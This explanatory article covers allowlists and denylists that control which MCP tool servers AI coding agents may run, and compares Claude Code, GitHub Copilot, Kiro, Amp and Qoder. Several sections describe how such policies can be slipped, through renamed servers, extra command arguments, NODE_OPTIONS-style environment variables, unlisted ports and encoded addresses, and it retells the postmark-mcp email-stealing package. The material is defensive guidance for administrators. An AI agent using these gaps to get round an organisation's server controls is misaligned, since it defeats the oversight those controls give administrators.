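# Allowlists and Denylists for AI Agent Tool Servers

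## What is a tool server, and what does it mean to allow or deny one?

A tool server is a program or online service that offers tools to an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions. The tools might read files, query a database, open a support ticket or send a message. An organisation whose staff use agents has to decide which tool servers those agents may connect to, and it can do so with an allowlist or a denylist. An allowlist lets only approved servers run, while a denylist lets any server run unless the organisation has blocked it.

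### The Model Context Protocol

Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Before then, developers usually wrote a separate connector for each pairing of a model and an outside system. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) call this an "M × N" problem in *Systematization of Knowledge*, since each of M model providers needed its own connector for each of N data sources. Anthropic offered a single protocol to replace those connectors in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. An application and a data source each implement MCP once, and the two can then work together. The Model Context Protocol project compares the protocol to a USB-C port.

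Adoption has been fast. The project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits in July 2026, when it released the current version of the specification. An unknown share of those downloads comes from automated builds, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people use MCP. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls MCP the de facto standard for this kind of connection and reports its use in production systems in finance, law and software development.

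The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the AI application the "host" and uses "client" for a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server. Outside the specification, people often use "client" for the whole application, as Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) observed in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. In that everyday sense, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and GitHub Copilot are clients.

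The client requests a list of tools from each server, which returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The project's own example is a weather tool that takes a location and, optionally, a choice of units. The client merges the lists from all its servers and gives the result to the model. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model picks the weather tool and fills in the location. The client sends the call to the server, which returns a line of text, and the client passes that text to the model. Servers can also supply data to read and reusable prompts, but an agent acts through the tools.

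The *Tools* section (2026) of the Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them based on the context and the user's request, without anyone naming them. Majeed and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary software library, where the programmer's code fixes which functions run and when. Connecting a server therefore lets the model call any tool the server offers, unless some other control narrows the choice.

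### Local and remote servers

A local server is a program that the client starts on the user's machine, and the two communicate through the program's standard input and output. A typical example is the MCP project's filesystem server, which lets an agent work with files on disk. A remote server runs on someone else's infrastructure, and the client reaches it over the web. Sentry, an error-monitoring company, runs one on its own platform.

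The two kinds put different things at risk. A local server runs with the same privileges as the client that starts it, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious one can execute any command those privileges permit. On a developer's laptop, that usually exposes source code, saved passwords and the keys to other machines. The project advises client makers to run local servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network, but a client can comply with the protocol without doing so.

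A remote server runs outside the user's machine, but it receives whatever the agent sends in its calls and has whatever access the user grants by signing in. That access can be broad. The NSA describes how users of GitHub's MCP server gave its tools blanket permission to act for them, which allowed compromised tools to copy material from private code repositories into public ones. Gaire and colleagues cite an earlier warning that people who confuse local programs with remote servers misjudge the privileges and exposure involved.

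Adding a server takes very little. In Claude Code one line is enough:

`claude mcp add --transport stdio example -- npx -y @example/mcp-server`

The part before the double dash tells Claude Code to register a local server under the label "example". The rest is the command that starts the server. `npx` downloads a package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, and runs it, while `-y` approves the installation in advance. Anyone can publish on npm, so a developer who copies this line from a web page may be letting a stranger's code run with the developer's own permissions whenever Claude Code starts the server. Adding the server usually requires only an ordinary user account. For a remote server, the line is even shorter because a web address replaces the command.

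A server can also come with a project. Anthropic lets teams commit a configuration file to a shared code repository, so that everyone who copies the repository gets the same list of servers. Other clients have similar files with different names. Majeed and colleagues examined 1,723 MCP applications on GitHub and found that 85.2% kept their server list in a file, but most of them used different file names. Package managers record traditional software dependencies in a standard place. MCP has no equivalent, so an administrator who wants to know which servers are in use has no single file to look for.

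### Allowlist and denylist

Allowlists and denylists both let approved servers run and block rejected ones. They differ on servers that the organisation has not examined, such as one published this morning. An allowlist blocks such a server, and a denylist lets it run. Security writers call these approaches "deny by default" and "allow by default".

Most organisations have considered very few of the available tool servers. Majeed and colleagues searched GitHub for applications, not servers, and excluded repositories with fewer than ten stars, but still found 2,732 that they classed as servers. No security team will review that many individually, so the default determines whether most servers are allowed.

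Allowlists and denylists filter tool servers but don't install them. In Claude Code, they apply to servers that a user, a plugin or the organisation has already configured, according to Anthropic's documentation for administrators. An allowlist entry permits a server to load, but somebody still has to add the server. A registry, by contrast, is a catalogue that people or programs can use to find servers, although some products use one as the source of the allowlist.

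The official wording of the two policies predates MCP. Both appear in *Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5* (2020), a catalogue of security controls for information systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under *CM-7(5) Authorized Software — Allow-By-Exception*, an organisation identifies the programs it authorises and applies a "deny-all, permit-by-exception" policy to the rest. Under *CM-7(4) Unauthorized Software — Deny-By-Exception*, it identifies the programs it forbids and applies an "allow-all, deny-by-exception" policy. Both controls, reproduced on myctrl.tools, require the organisation to review and update its list at an interval it chooses. Older documents call these lists "whitelists" and "blacklists". NIST now defines a blocklist, another word for a denylist, as a documented list of elements that an organisation blocks by policy.

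These controls concern software that runs on a system, so they apply directly to a local tool server. They fit a remote server less well because it runs elsewhere, although the guidance for the deny-by-exception control also allows for prohibiting websites and network addresses in the same way. In a related set of requirements, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, NIST calls whitelisting "the stronger of the two policies" for restricting which programs run.

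### Fail-safe defaults

The reasoning behind that judgement goes back to the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for keeping the users of one machine from reading or altering information without authority. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", was to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so that users have no access unless a rule grants it. The paper credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965.

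Saltzer and Schroeder gave several reasons for denying access by default. They wrote that a careful design rests on arguments for why something should be accessible, rather than why it should not. Under an allowlist, the person who wants a tool server has to say what it is for, whereas under a denylist the security team has to discover the server and then find something wrong with it. Saltzer and Schroeder also pointed out that in a large system some objects will be "inadequately considered", and that for those a default of no permission is safer.

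Their remaining argument is about how quickly mistakes are noticed. If an administrator misspells an entry on an allowlist, the error blocks a server that someone needs, and that person complains. The same mistake on a denylist lets the unwanted server run, and in normal use nothing looks wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder expected the first kind of error to surface quickly and the second to go unnoticed.

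That largely holds for tool servers, but people can detect a refusal quickly only if they can tell that it is one. Anthropic warns administrators that when a policy blocks a server in Claude Code, the server may disappear from the user's session with no sign that policy is the reason. The user sees a broken tool and may spend an afternoon on the wrong problem. The outcome is still safe in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, but the error takes longer to find than they assumed.

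They described all eight principles, including fail-safe defaults, as warnings of possible trouble in a design rather than laws, and drew them from experience with shared systems. Another of the eight is "psychological acceptability", which means that protection should be easy enough for people to apply correctly and routinely. An allowlist that takes three weeks to admit a harmless server does badly by that standard, and the case for denylists rests largely on this sort of friction.

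### Starting a server, offering a tool, approving a call

Server allowlists and denylists control whether a server may start or connect. People often confuse this decision with two later ones: which of a running server's tools the agent may call, and whether a person must approve each call.

In Claude Code, administrators restrict servers with an allowlist and a denylist, and restrict tools with separate permission rules, which can deny one tool while leaving the rest of its server available. Each system has its own setting to stop users from adding to what the administrator allows. Anthropic cautions that locking the permission rules does not enforce the server allowlist, so an administrator who sets only that lock may wrongly believe that servers are restricted too.

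Approval of individual calls is largely up to the client. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not require any particular way of asking. Of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied, 77.2% let someone enable or disable servers or tools, but only 37.2% asked for approval before a tool ran. For example, NextChat sends the model's request straight to the tool and writes a line in a log, while ChatMCP opens a dialog that the user must accept or cancel. The sample consists of projects with public code on GitHub, so the percentages may not apply to closed commercial products, but they do show that nobody can assume a client will ask for approval.

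Connecting an account adds to the confusion. The NSA notes that many clients ask users to consent when a server first requests access to an account such as GitHub, and again before a particular action. Agreeing to the first request does not determine what the agent later does with that access.

Per-call approval cannot replace a list of allowed or denied servers, because a local server runs code on the user's machine before the model calls any of its tools. A malicious package can do its damage at that point without triggering an approval request. A list of servers cannot replace per-call approval either, because an allowed server may offer a tool that deletes records, and the list does not control when the agent uses it.

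The MCP standard defines the messages that pass between client and server, but not whether a server may start. As Majeed and colleagues point out, it also leaves each application to work out how to declare the servers it uses. Any allowlist or denylist therefore has to be implemented in the client or in something the organisation puts around it, and its strength depends on that product, including how the product matches a server to its entry on the list.

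### The default

An organisation that has set no policy effectively has an empty denylist, because by default anyone who uses Claude Code can connect any MCP server. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria, but it does not audit any MCP server for security, and users can also connect servers from outside the directory.

Any protection at this stage depends on the individual user. Anthropic advises people to verify that they trust a server before connecting it. When a server arrives in a shared repository's configuration file, Claude Code does not use it until the user approves it, and the repository cannot approve its own servers. The MCP project also requires any client that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the full command and wait for explicit consent. These checks are useful, but they rely on the person who wanted the server, who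 often cannot judge the package behind the command.

Administrators can decide which tool servers users may connect to. In Claude Code, they can block specific servers by name or address, permit only servers on an allowlist, deploy a fixed set that users cannot add to, or turn MCP off entirely.

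## How does a client decide whether a server may start?

Before Claude Code starts or connects to a server, it checks the label the user gave the server, and the server's web address or start command, against the organisation's lists. It does not examine the server's code. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* explains the rules in enough detail for an administrator to work out most decisions by hand. GitHub Copilot's policy file looks almost the same, but Copilot combines lists differently, and some other clients look servers up in a registry.

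### Three checks in a fixed order

Claude Code reads settings from four places, which Anthropic calls scopes. They are the administrator's managed settings, a user's personal settings, the settings shared through a project's repository, and a user's private settings for a single project. Any scope can contain an allowlist, a denylist or both. Claude Code first merges all the allowlists into one and all the denylists into one.

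The client then checks the server against the denylist. A match on its address, command or name blocks the server, even if it also matches an allowlist entry.

If the denylist doesn't block a server, the client checks the allowlist. If no scope defines one, the server loads. Otherwise, the server needs a matching entry, although a few kinds of server are exempt, including most of those the organisation deploys itself.

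Merging denylists from every scope is harmless, because a denylist can only block servers. A user can, for example, block a server for themselves that the organisation has deployed. Merging allowlists is riskier, because a user can add an entry for an unapproved server to a settings file on their own machine, and Claude Code will treat it like one the administrator wrote. Anthropic calls this a soft allowlist. A project's shared settings can also extend the list, so a repository could include both a server and the entry that permits it, although the user would still have to approve the server.

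An administrator can close this gap by setting `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` to `true`. Claude Code then ignores every allowlist except the managed one, but still merges denylists from all scopes. The setting contains no servers, and Anthropic tells administrators to set it together with an allowlist. If an organisation distributes managed settings through more than one channel, such as a file on each machine and a policy from Anthropic's servers, the setting applies if any channel turns it on, and the allowlist comes from the highest-ranked channel that has one. Clients older than version 2.1.273 do not combine the channels in this way.

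Claude Code runs the three checks again when a user reconnects a server or turns a disabled one back on. A user who tries to add a forbidden server at the command line gets the error "explicitly blocked by enterprise policy" if the denylist caused it, or "not allowed by enterprise policy" if the allowlist did. Servers disappear without an error only when the user had configured them before the rule took effect.

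### An unset list and an empty one

In Claude Code, an unset allowlist permits every server, while an empty one permits almost none. In the third check, Claude Code compares a server with the allowlist only if one is set. If the allowlist is empty, every server fails the check except those that skip it. Unset and empty denylists both block no servers.

This matters most when an administrator removes the last approved server from the list. Leaving `"allowedMcpServers": []` in the file blocks nearly everything, while deleting the whole line allows any server that the denylist doesn't cover, even though the two edits look equivalent. GitHub Copilot follows the same convention. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* tells administrators to omit the key to allow all servers and to use an empty list to block all but the built-in ones.

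Other products reduce the risk by making the default a separate choice. In Qoder, a coding assistant, an administrator picks one of three modes: allow all, rule-based access or block all. According to Qoder's *MCP Access Control*, rule-based access requires at least one rule, and the administrator cannot delete the last one while that mode is on. Allowing every server therefore requires selecting "Allow all". But Amp, another coding agent, has a problem similar to Claude Code's, because an administrator who clears the registry address in its settings removes the restriction.

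### Addresses, commands and names

Each entry on a Claude Code allowlist or denylist identifies servers by one matching rule. `serverUrl` entries match a remote server's web address, `serverCommand` entries match the command that starts a local server, and `serverName` entries match the server's label in the user's configuration.

#### Web addresses

An address entry can use an asterisk as a wildcard. `https://mcp.example.com/*` covers every path on one host, and `https://*.example.com/*` covers every subdomain. An entry with no path, such as `https://mcp.example.com`, also covers every path. Matching is case-sensitive for the path but not for the host name.

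A port is the numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections. Web addresses normally omit it because browsers assume 443 for `https` and 80 for `http`. When an entry names no port, Claude Code matches only the default port if the host name is written in full, but every port if the host name contains an asterisk. So a denylist entry for `https://staging.example.com/*` does not block a server at `https://staging.example.com:8443/api`. To block the host on all ports under both `http` and `https`, Anthropic gives the pattern `*://staging.example.com:*/*`. This rule was added to the documentation only in autumn 2026, so administrators who wrote their entries earlier have reason to reread them.

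#### Start commands

A command entry lists the program and its arguments, and Claude Code requires all of them to match in the same order. `["npx", "-y", "server"]` does not match the same command without `-y` or with an extra flag at the end. GitHub Copilot has the same requirement. The sample policy in its documentation approves one server with `["cmd", "/c", "uvx", "markitdown-mcp"]`, which is how a Windows machine would start it. A developer on a Mac who runs `uvx markitdown-mcp` would need a second entry for the same software.

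Strict matching is safe on an allowlist but sometimes annoying, since a harmless variation in the command keeps the server from starting. It weakens a denylist because a denied command no longer matches the list once a user adds a meaningless argument.

Claude Code also ignores the `env` block of a local server's configuration when it makes the comparison. This block sets environment variables, which are named values that a program reads when it starts. An entry for `["node", "server.js"]` therefore matches that command with any `env` values. Anthropic warns that some variables change what Node.js loads at startup, so a user can keep the approved command and still run other code. An administrator who needs to control the variables has to define the whole server in a managed file.

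Amp deals with the same weakness by blocking any server whose configuration sets an environment variable that changes what a package runner executes. Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* lists `NODE_OPTIONS`, `PATH` and `HOME` among these variables.

Entries can also contain variables. The command entry `["${HOME}/bin/server"]` matches a server in each user's home directory, because Claude Code fills in the variable before it compares. Suppose a company approves `["${TOOLS}/server"]`. If Claude Code took the value of `TOOLS` from a project's settings file, the project could set it to one of its own folders and have the program there approved. Since version 2.1.219, Claude Code has filled in allowlist entries from a fixed environment that project and user settings cannot change. It also ignores an address on the allowlist if filling in a variable would change the scheme, the host or the range of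 paths. The equivalent denylist entry still applies, so an ambiguous address can only block a server.

A user can still influence the result by setting `TOOLS` in the terminal before launching Claude Code from it, because the fixed environment includes that terminal's variables. Anthropic therefore advises administrators to use literal addresses and commands in any entry they rely on for enforcement.

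#### Names

A name entry matches the label exactly, with no wildcards. The label is whatever the user typed when adding the server, and nothing ties it to a particular program or publisher. If an allowlist permits the name `github`, a user can give that name to any server, and so can anyone who persuades the user to paste in a ready-made configuration. Anthropic states that a name entry in either list "is not a security control". GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (August 2026) uses the same phrase and describes name matching as a convenience.

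Names are just as weak on a denylist, where a user can escape a rule by renaming the server. A name can also change without anyone trying to evade the rule. Claude Code can load connectors, which are remote servers that a user has linked to a claude.ai account, and their names come from claude.ai. An administrator can block the Slack connector by denying `claude.ai Slack`, but that entry stops working if the display name changes or if a second connector with the same name causes a number to be added to it, whereas an entry for the server's address keeps working in both cases.

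Name entries protect only against accidents, but they are quick to write and easy to read. A blocked name is also a clear signal to a user who isn't trying to get around the policy.

### How one entry switches off the names

If a Claude Code allowlist contains any `serverUrl` entry, remote servers must match a listed address rather than a name. Likewise, if it contains any `serverCommand` entry, local servers must match a listed command rather than a name. Without these rules, a user could get an unlisted server through by giving it an approved name.

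Local and remote servers stop being matched by name independently of each other. Suppose an allowlist contains the name `github` and one approved start command. A local server must now match that command, even if it is labelled `github`. A remote server labelled `github` is still allowed by name, whatever its address, because the list contains no address entries. An administrator who sees the command entry might wrongly assume that names no longer matter for remote servers either.

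If the allowlist contains only addresses, no local server can load, because local servers have no address to match. Likewise, if it contains only commands, no remote server can load. Names on the denylist always apply, whatever the allowlist contains.

### A worked policy

The following policy is short, but a reader could easily misjudge two of its results.

```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
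  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://*.example.com/*" },
    { "serverName": "notes" }
  ],
  "deniedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://staging.example.com/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["npx", "-y", "@example/old-notes"] }
  ]
}
```

The administrator wants staff to reach the company's own remote servers, except the one on the staging machine, and to run a local note-taking server. An old version of the note-taking server has a fault, so the denylist includes the command that starts that version. The table shows whether each server may start under Claude Code's rules as of November 2026.

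| Server | Label | Verdict | Reason |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Remote, `https://mcp.example.com/api` | `api` | Allowed | The address matches the wildcard entry, and nothing on the denylist matches. |
| Remote, `https://staging.example.com/mcp` | `staging` | Blocked | The address matches both lists, and the denylist wins. |
| Remote, `https://staging.example.com:8443/mcp` | `staging` | Allowed | The denylist entry covers port 443 only, while the wildcard entry covers every port. |
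| Remote, `https://notes.example.org/mcp` | `notes` | Blocked | The allowlist contains an address entry, so the label does not count for a remote server. |
| Local, `node server.js` | `notes` | Allowed | The allowlist contains no command entry, so the label is enough. |
| Local, `npx -y @example/old-notes` | `notes` | Blocked | The command is on the denylist, and the approved label cannot override it. |

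The third and fifth verdicts are probably not what the administrator intended. The third comes from the port rule, and changing the denylist entry to `*://staging.example.com:*/*` fixes it. The fifth is more serious because any program on the user's machine can run as a tool server as long as its label is `notes`, including the faulty old version if the user starts it with one extra argument.

Adding `{ "serverCommand": ["npx", "-y", "@example/notes"] }` to the allowlist solves this. Every local server then has to match that exact command, so `node server.js` fails, and so does the old version however the user starts it. The administrator can delete the name entry, which no longer matches anything because stricter rules now apply to both kinds of server. Staff who run the right package with a slightly different command will also lose their server, so the administrator needs to warn them beforehand.

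The denylist is still useful after this change. Its staging entry makes an exception to a broad wildcard, which the allowlist could do only by naming every permitted subdomain.

### From no restriction to a fixed set

Anthropic describes eight patterns for controlling servers in Claude Code, ranging from no control to turning MCP off. Most are different combinations of the same three or four settings.

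| Pattern | What users can run | What the administrator sets |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| No restrictions | Any server | Nothing |
| Provided servers | Any server, along with remote servers that the organisation supplies to everyone | `managedMcpServers` |
| Denylist only | Any server that is not on the list | `deniedMcpServers` |
| Soft allowlist | Listed servers and any that users add to their own allowlists | `allowedMcpServers` |
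| Plugin servers only | Servers that come inside plugins, but none from users' or projects' own server configuration files | `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`, with `mcp` in its list |
| Approved catalogue | Listed servers only, and users choose which of them to add | `allowedMcpServers` and `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` |
| Fixed deployment | The same set for everyone, with no additions | `managed-mcp.json`, containing the servers |
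| MCP disabled | Nothing | `managed-mcp.json`, with an empty set of servers |

The order is approximate. "Provided servers" restricts nobody, and the strictness of "Plugin servers only" depends on which plugins staff can install. Most rows also have exceptions for servers that the client or the organisation supplies in another way.

An organisation with an approved catalogue needs its own way to show users what is in it, because Claude Code has no built-in list of permitted servers to browse. Anthropic suggests publishing the approved servers on an internal wiki with the commands to add them, or packaging them as plugins that users can install from a managed marketplace.

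In a fixed deployment, the administrator puts a file called `managed-mcp.json` in a protected system folder on each machine, usually with device-management software, and Claude Code loads only the servers in that file. On a workstation, Claude Code exits with an error at startup if a user passes extra servers as a command-line option. A denylist, including one in the user's own settings, can still remove servers from the set.

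Any user of the machine can read the file, so it should not contain passwords or keys. It can instead contain a variable such as `${API_KEY}`, which Claude Code fills in from each user's environment. If a server's address or command includes a variable, the user's environment helps determine which server it is, so the set of servers is not entirely fixed. Claude Code therefore still checks such servers against any allowlist, whereas it trusts the other servers in the file.

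The scope of that test shrank twice in 2026. Before version 2.1.259, every server in the file had to pass the allowlist if there was one. After that, only servers with variables did. Since a release on 20 October, a server with variables only in its `env` block no longer needs an entry either (Anthropic changelog, 2026). Some administrators had used the allowlist to keep particular managed servers switched off. Those servers start loading without a prompt or notice when users upgrade, unless a denylist entry blocks them.

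### GitHub Copilot's policy layers

GitHub added central allowlists and denylists for its Copilot clients in August 2026. The keys, `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers`, and the three matching rules have the same names as in Claude Code. An enterprise puts the lists in `managed-settings.json`, which it can deliver from a repository on GitHub, through device-management software or directly on each machine.

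The important difference between Claude Code and Copilot is how they combine allowlists. Without its lock, Claude Code requires a server to be on only one of them, while Copilot requires it to be on every one that exists. If the policy from GitHub permits Sentry and Playwright (a browser-automation tool) and the file on the machine permits Sentry and Figma, Copilot can run only Sentry. Both products block a server that is on any denylist.

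Copilot intersects the lists, so an extra list can only make the policy stricter, and Copilot needs no separate lock. However, a server that an administrator adds to one list still won't run if it is missing from another. VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* recommends configuring overlapping controls in one system where possible, and describes a diagnostic command that shows the effective policy and its source. Enterprises can also mark the keys as overridable, which lets a team replace the central list with its own.

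Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, treats server names the same way Claude Code does. Once the allowlist contains a command entry, local servers must match a command, and once it contains an address entry, remote servers must match an address. VS Code checks commands and addresses again after filling in any variables. If a user edits a server's configuration, the server must still match the rules, even if it keeps its original name.

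GitHub also specifies how its clients standardize an address before comparing it. They convert the host name to lower case, remove the default port, and decode characters written as numeric codes, so that `%65vil` becomes `evil`. Otherwise, a user could get past the denylist by writing a denied address in an unusual form. Wildcards in the host part cannot match past the slash into the path, so a pattern for one company's subdomains does not match an unrelated site with the company's name in its path.

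The same policy can produce different verdicts in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. GitHub's reference contains no equivalent of Claude Code's rule that a wildcard host matches every port. Copilot's command entries do not support variables, and its denylist does not apply to its built-in servers. An organisation that uses both clients can start from the same list, but it should test a few borderline servers in each.

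### Clients that consult a registry

Other clients store only the address of a registry in their settings. The registry is a catalogue of approved servers hosted by the organisation, and the client refuses any server that isn't in it. GitHub offered this method before its managed settings. GitHub's *Restrict MCP server access to a custom registry* describes a choice between "Allow all" and "Registry only", but advises administrators to use managed settings instead.

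The reason for that advice is that the registry check compares only the server's name or identifier, and a user can defeat it by editing a configuration file, as GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* explains. Name entries have the same weakness, but here an administrator has no stricter rule to add. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* calls the registry method a public preview that is "not prioritized for development". In VS Code from version 1.145 onwards, a managed allowlist takes precedence over the registry for the servers that the editor itself manages. A server in the registry but not on the allowlist doesn't run, and one on the allowlist but not in the registry does, so the registry only helps users find servers.

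Registry checks can be stronger than this. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, uses the registry to decide both whether a server may start and how it starts. According to Kiro's *MCP*, the administrator writes a file in a cut-down version of the standard MCP registry format and publishes it on a web server. Each entry contains a version number and either an address or a package with its arguments, and users cannot edit those values. Kiro builds the command from the registry entry, so users have no command to disguise.

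Kiro fetches the file at startup and every 24 hours after that. If a server is no longer in the file, Kiro terminates it and prevents the user from adding it back. If the user has a different version from the one in the file, Kiro restarts the server with the approved version. A client that stays open can therefore keep running a withdrawn server for most of a day, which is a long delay if the administrator withdrew it because of an attack. Qoder's clients usually pick up a policy change in about five minutes.

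Kiro users can still set extra environment variables for local servers, and their values override the registry's. Kiro allows this so people can supply their own keys and folder paths, but a variable could also change what an approved command loads, a risk Anthropic warns about. Kiro also cautions that users with administrator rights on the machine can get around these controls because the client enforces them.

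Amp works out which package the command in the user's configuration would run and checks that package's name against the registry. Users may add ordinary options or ask for any version, since approval covers the package name and not a particular release. Amp blocks options that would bring in other code, such as `uvx --with`, which installs additional packages alongside the approved one. It also refuses direct web addresses, local folders and alternative package indexes.

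Claude Code matches commands exactly, so its check doesn't depend on how `npx` or `uvx` work, but the administrator has to list every acceptable variation of a command. Amp handles those variations automatically, as long as its developers know every option and variable that could change what a runner executes. Amp blocks the options "known to add packages" and allows others for compatibility, so its check on options is itself a denylist. If a package runner gains a new option that loads outside code, Amp will presumably allow it until someone updates the check.

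### When the client cannot read the policy

A client sometimes has to decide whether to start a server when it can't read the current policy. The machine may be offline, the service that holds the policy may be down, or an administrator may have saved the policy file with a missing bracket. A client that fails closed blocks servers in these situations. One that fails open lets them run, so its allowlist offers no protection during the failure.

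GitHub says that Copilot's policies fail closed, and that a malformed or unverifiable configuration leads to a block. By default, Copilot's command-line client and desktop app cache the policy for an hour, but they can use an older copy if a later download fails. Although this lets developers keep working during an outage, a newly denied server may still run on a machine that has an older policy. A user could deliberately keep the older policy in use by blocking the connection.

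For organisations that cannot accept this, GitHub provides a setting called `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, which makes the client download the policy every time it starts. If the download fails, the command-line client and the app restrict the affected operations, and VS Code blocks Copilot's features until a download succeeds. Staff therefore need a network connection whenever they start the client. The administrator also has to deliver the setting through device management or a file on the machine, because a machine that has never contacted GitHub would not have a setting stored only on GitHub's servers.

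If the machine that starts an MCP server cannot reach the registry, it blocks every MCP server it would start. Amp does not describe any fallback. The user's own computer checks local servers, while Amp's website checks remote servers that users add in settings. If a company hosts its registry on an internal network, local servers work for staff on that network, but remote servers stay blocked for everyone until the company makes the registry reachable from outside. An administrator who didn't know where the check runs could spend a long time looking for the mistake in the registry file.

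If the Kiro client cannot reach the service that holds its governance settings, it turns MCP off entirely and shows the user a message saying so. Kiro describes these episodes as usually brief. Qoder uses its most recent valid policy and, if it has none, blocks all servers except its built-in ones. This approach is close to Copilot's default and has the same drawback of acting on old rules.

Claude Code's managed file can fail in the unsafe direction. If Claude Code isn't reading `managed-mcp.json`, because it is in the wrong folder or because of the permissions on the folders above it, users' own servers keep loading as though there were no policy. Anthropic gives administrators two tests to run on a managed machine. The first is to list the active servers and confirm that only the organisation's appear. The second is to try to add a made-up server:

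`claude mcp add --transport http test https://example.com/mcp`

If the policy is working, Claude Code refuses before it contacts the server's address and reports that the organisation's configuration has exclusive control. This check is useful with any of these clients, since a policy that has failed open looks normal to the users it was supposed to restrict.

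## What does each list stop, and what does it let through?

A client can apply its list correctly and still make the wrong decision, because most servers aren't on the list. A denylist lets a harmful server run if nobody has identified it yet, and that server could steal an organisation's source code or passwords. An allowlist blocks a useful server that nobody has reviewed yet, so people may lose time or go without a tool they need. Administrators can also mistakenly deny a harmless server or approve a harmful one.

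### How many servers neither list covers

On 8 September 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) opened its official registry, where any developer can add a server. *One Year of MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) reports close to two thousand entries by late November. Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 for *Same Name, Different Server* and counted 21,643 servers. The registry therefore grew roughly elevenfold in nine months, or by about 70 registrations a day, although some of the servers probably existed before their developers registered them.

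Other catalogues are far larger. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected 414,733 records from 17 marketplaces. After they discarded unusable records and merged duplicates, 124,267 separate projects with public source code remained. That total excludes remote services whose code is private. An organisation that has reviewed 50 of these projects has covered about 0.04% of them.

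Many of the rest have security flaws, even if their developers mean no harm. Kraishan ran a pattern-matching scanner over the code of 14,353 registered servers and flagged a serious problem in 11.1% of them. A manual check of 414 results found many false alarms, which lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimated that between 3.1% and 8.6% of more than 19,000 server repositories had exploitable flaws. Databases of malicious packages don't normally include software with accidental flaws, so a denylist copied from one would let nearly all of these servers run.

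### The delay before an entry takes effect

A denylist stops a malicious server only after somebody discovers what the server does and publishes the finding where administrators will see it. An administrator then has to add an entry, and each client has to load the new list, which may take minutes or hours depending on the product. Discovery usually takes much longer, and an organisation can't speed it up unless it searches for malicious servers itself.

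The delay matters more when the server is available for less time. Suppose people install a malicious server at a steady rate for 90 days. A denylist entry that takes effect after nine days prevents 90% of the installations. If the server is available for only eight days, the same entry prevents none. An attacker can therefore evade a denylist by running a short campaign, then repeating it under a new name that needs its own entry.

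### postmark-mcp

The best-known malicious MCP server, `postmark-mcp`, was similarly short-lived. Postmark sends email for other companies' software, and its own MCP server, available on GitHub, lets an agent send email through a Postmark account. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to the company copied that code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. Postmark's *Security Alert* says the company had never published its server on npm.

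The security company Koi discovered the attack. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled. Recipients couldn't see the extra address, and the agent received the usual message that the email had gone out.

Koi's report contains no dates, but The Hacker News (2025) gives the dates of the first upload and the harmful release, and Snyk, another security company, has a timeline of the versions. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* says that Koi published its findings on a Thursday, which must have been 25 September. The first public malware record is *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) in OSV, an open database of software vulnerabilities.

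| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 15 September | The developer publishes version 1.0.0 on npm. | The Hacker News, Snyk |
| 15 to 17 September | More versions follow in quick succession, all clean up to 1.0.15. | Snyk, Koi |
| 17 September | Version 1.0.16 starts copying emails. The last version, 1.0.18, comes out the same day. | The Hacker News, Snyk |
| By 25 September | Koi contacts the developer, who deletes the package from npm. It has had 1,643 downloads. | Koi, Snyk, The Hacker News |
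| 26 September | OSV publishes its record at 04:14 UTC. | OSV |

The dates show that the developer released all the clean versions of the package within about two days, and that the harmful ones were available for about eight. Koi's report can give the impression that the package was better established, because it warns of tools that stay legitimate "for months" and mentions 1,500 downloads a week. The report is consistent with the dates if "months" refers to the general danger and not to this package, since a package with 1,643 downloads in ten days could easily have had 1,500 of them in one week. Koi counts fifteen clean versions, but 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 would make sixteen, so the developer may have skipped a number.

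Nobody knows how many people the attack affected. The 1,643 downloads include the clean versions, and one person or automated system can download a package many times. Koi assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, and from that estimated 300 affected organisations and between 3,000 and 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi sells a product that blocks packages like this one, and it admits that these figures are guesswork.

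After the developer deleted the package, copies that people had already installed kept working and kept sending him their emails. An administrator who saw the OSV record on 26 September could still use a denylist to stop those copies from starting. The denylist entry could not have prevented new installations from npm, because the package was already gone. Koi says that its software flagged version 1.0.16 as soon as the change appeared, so its customers may have been protected sooner, but its public report came eight days after the release.

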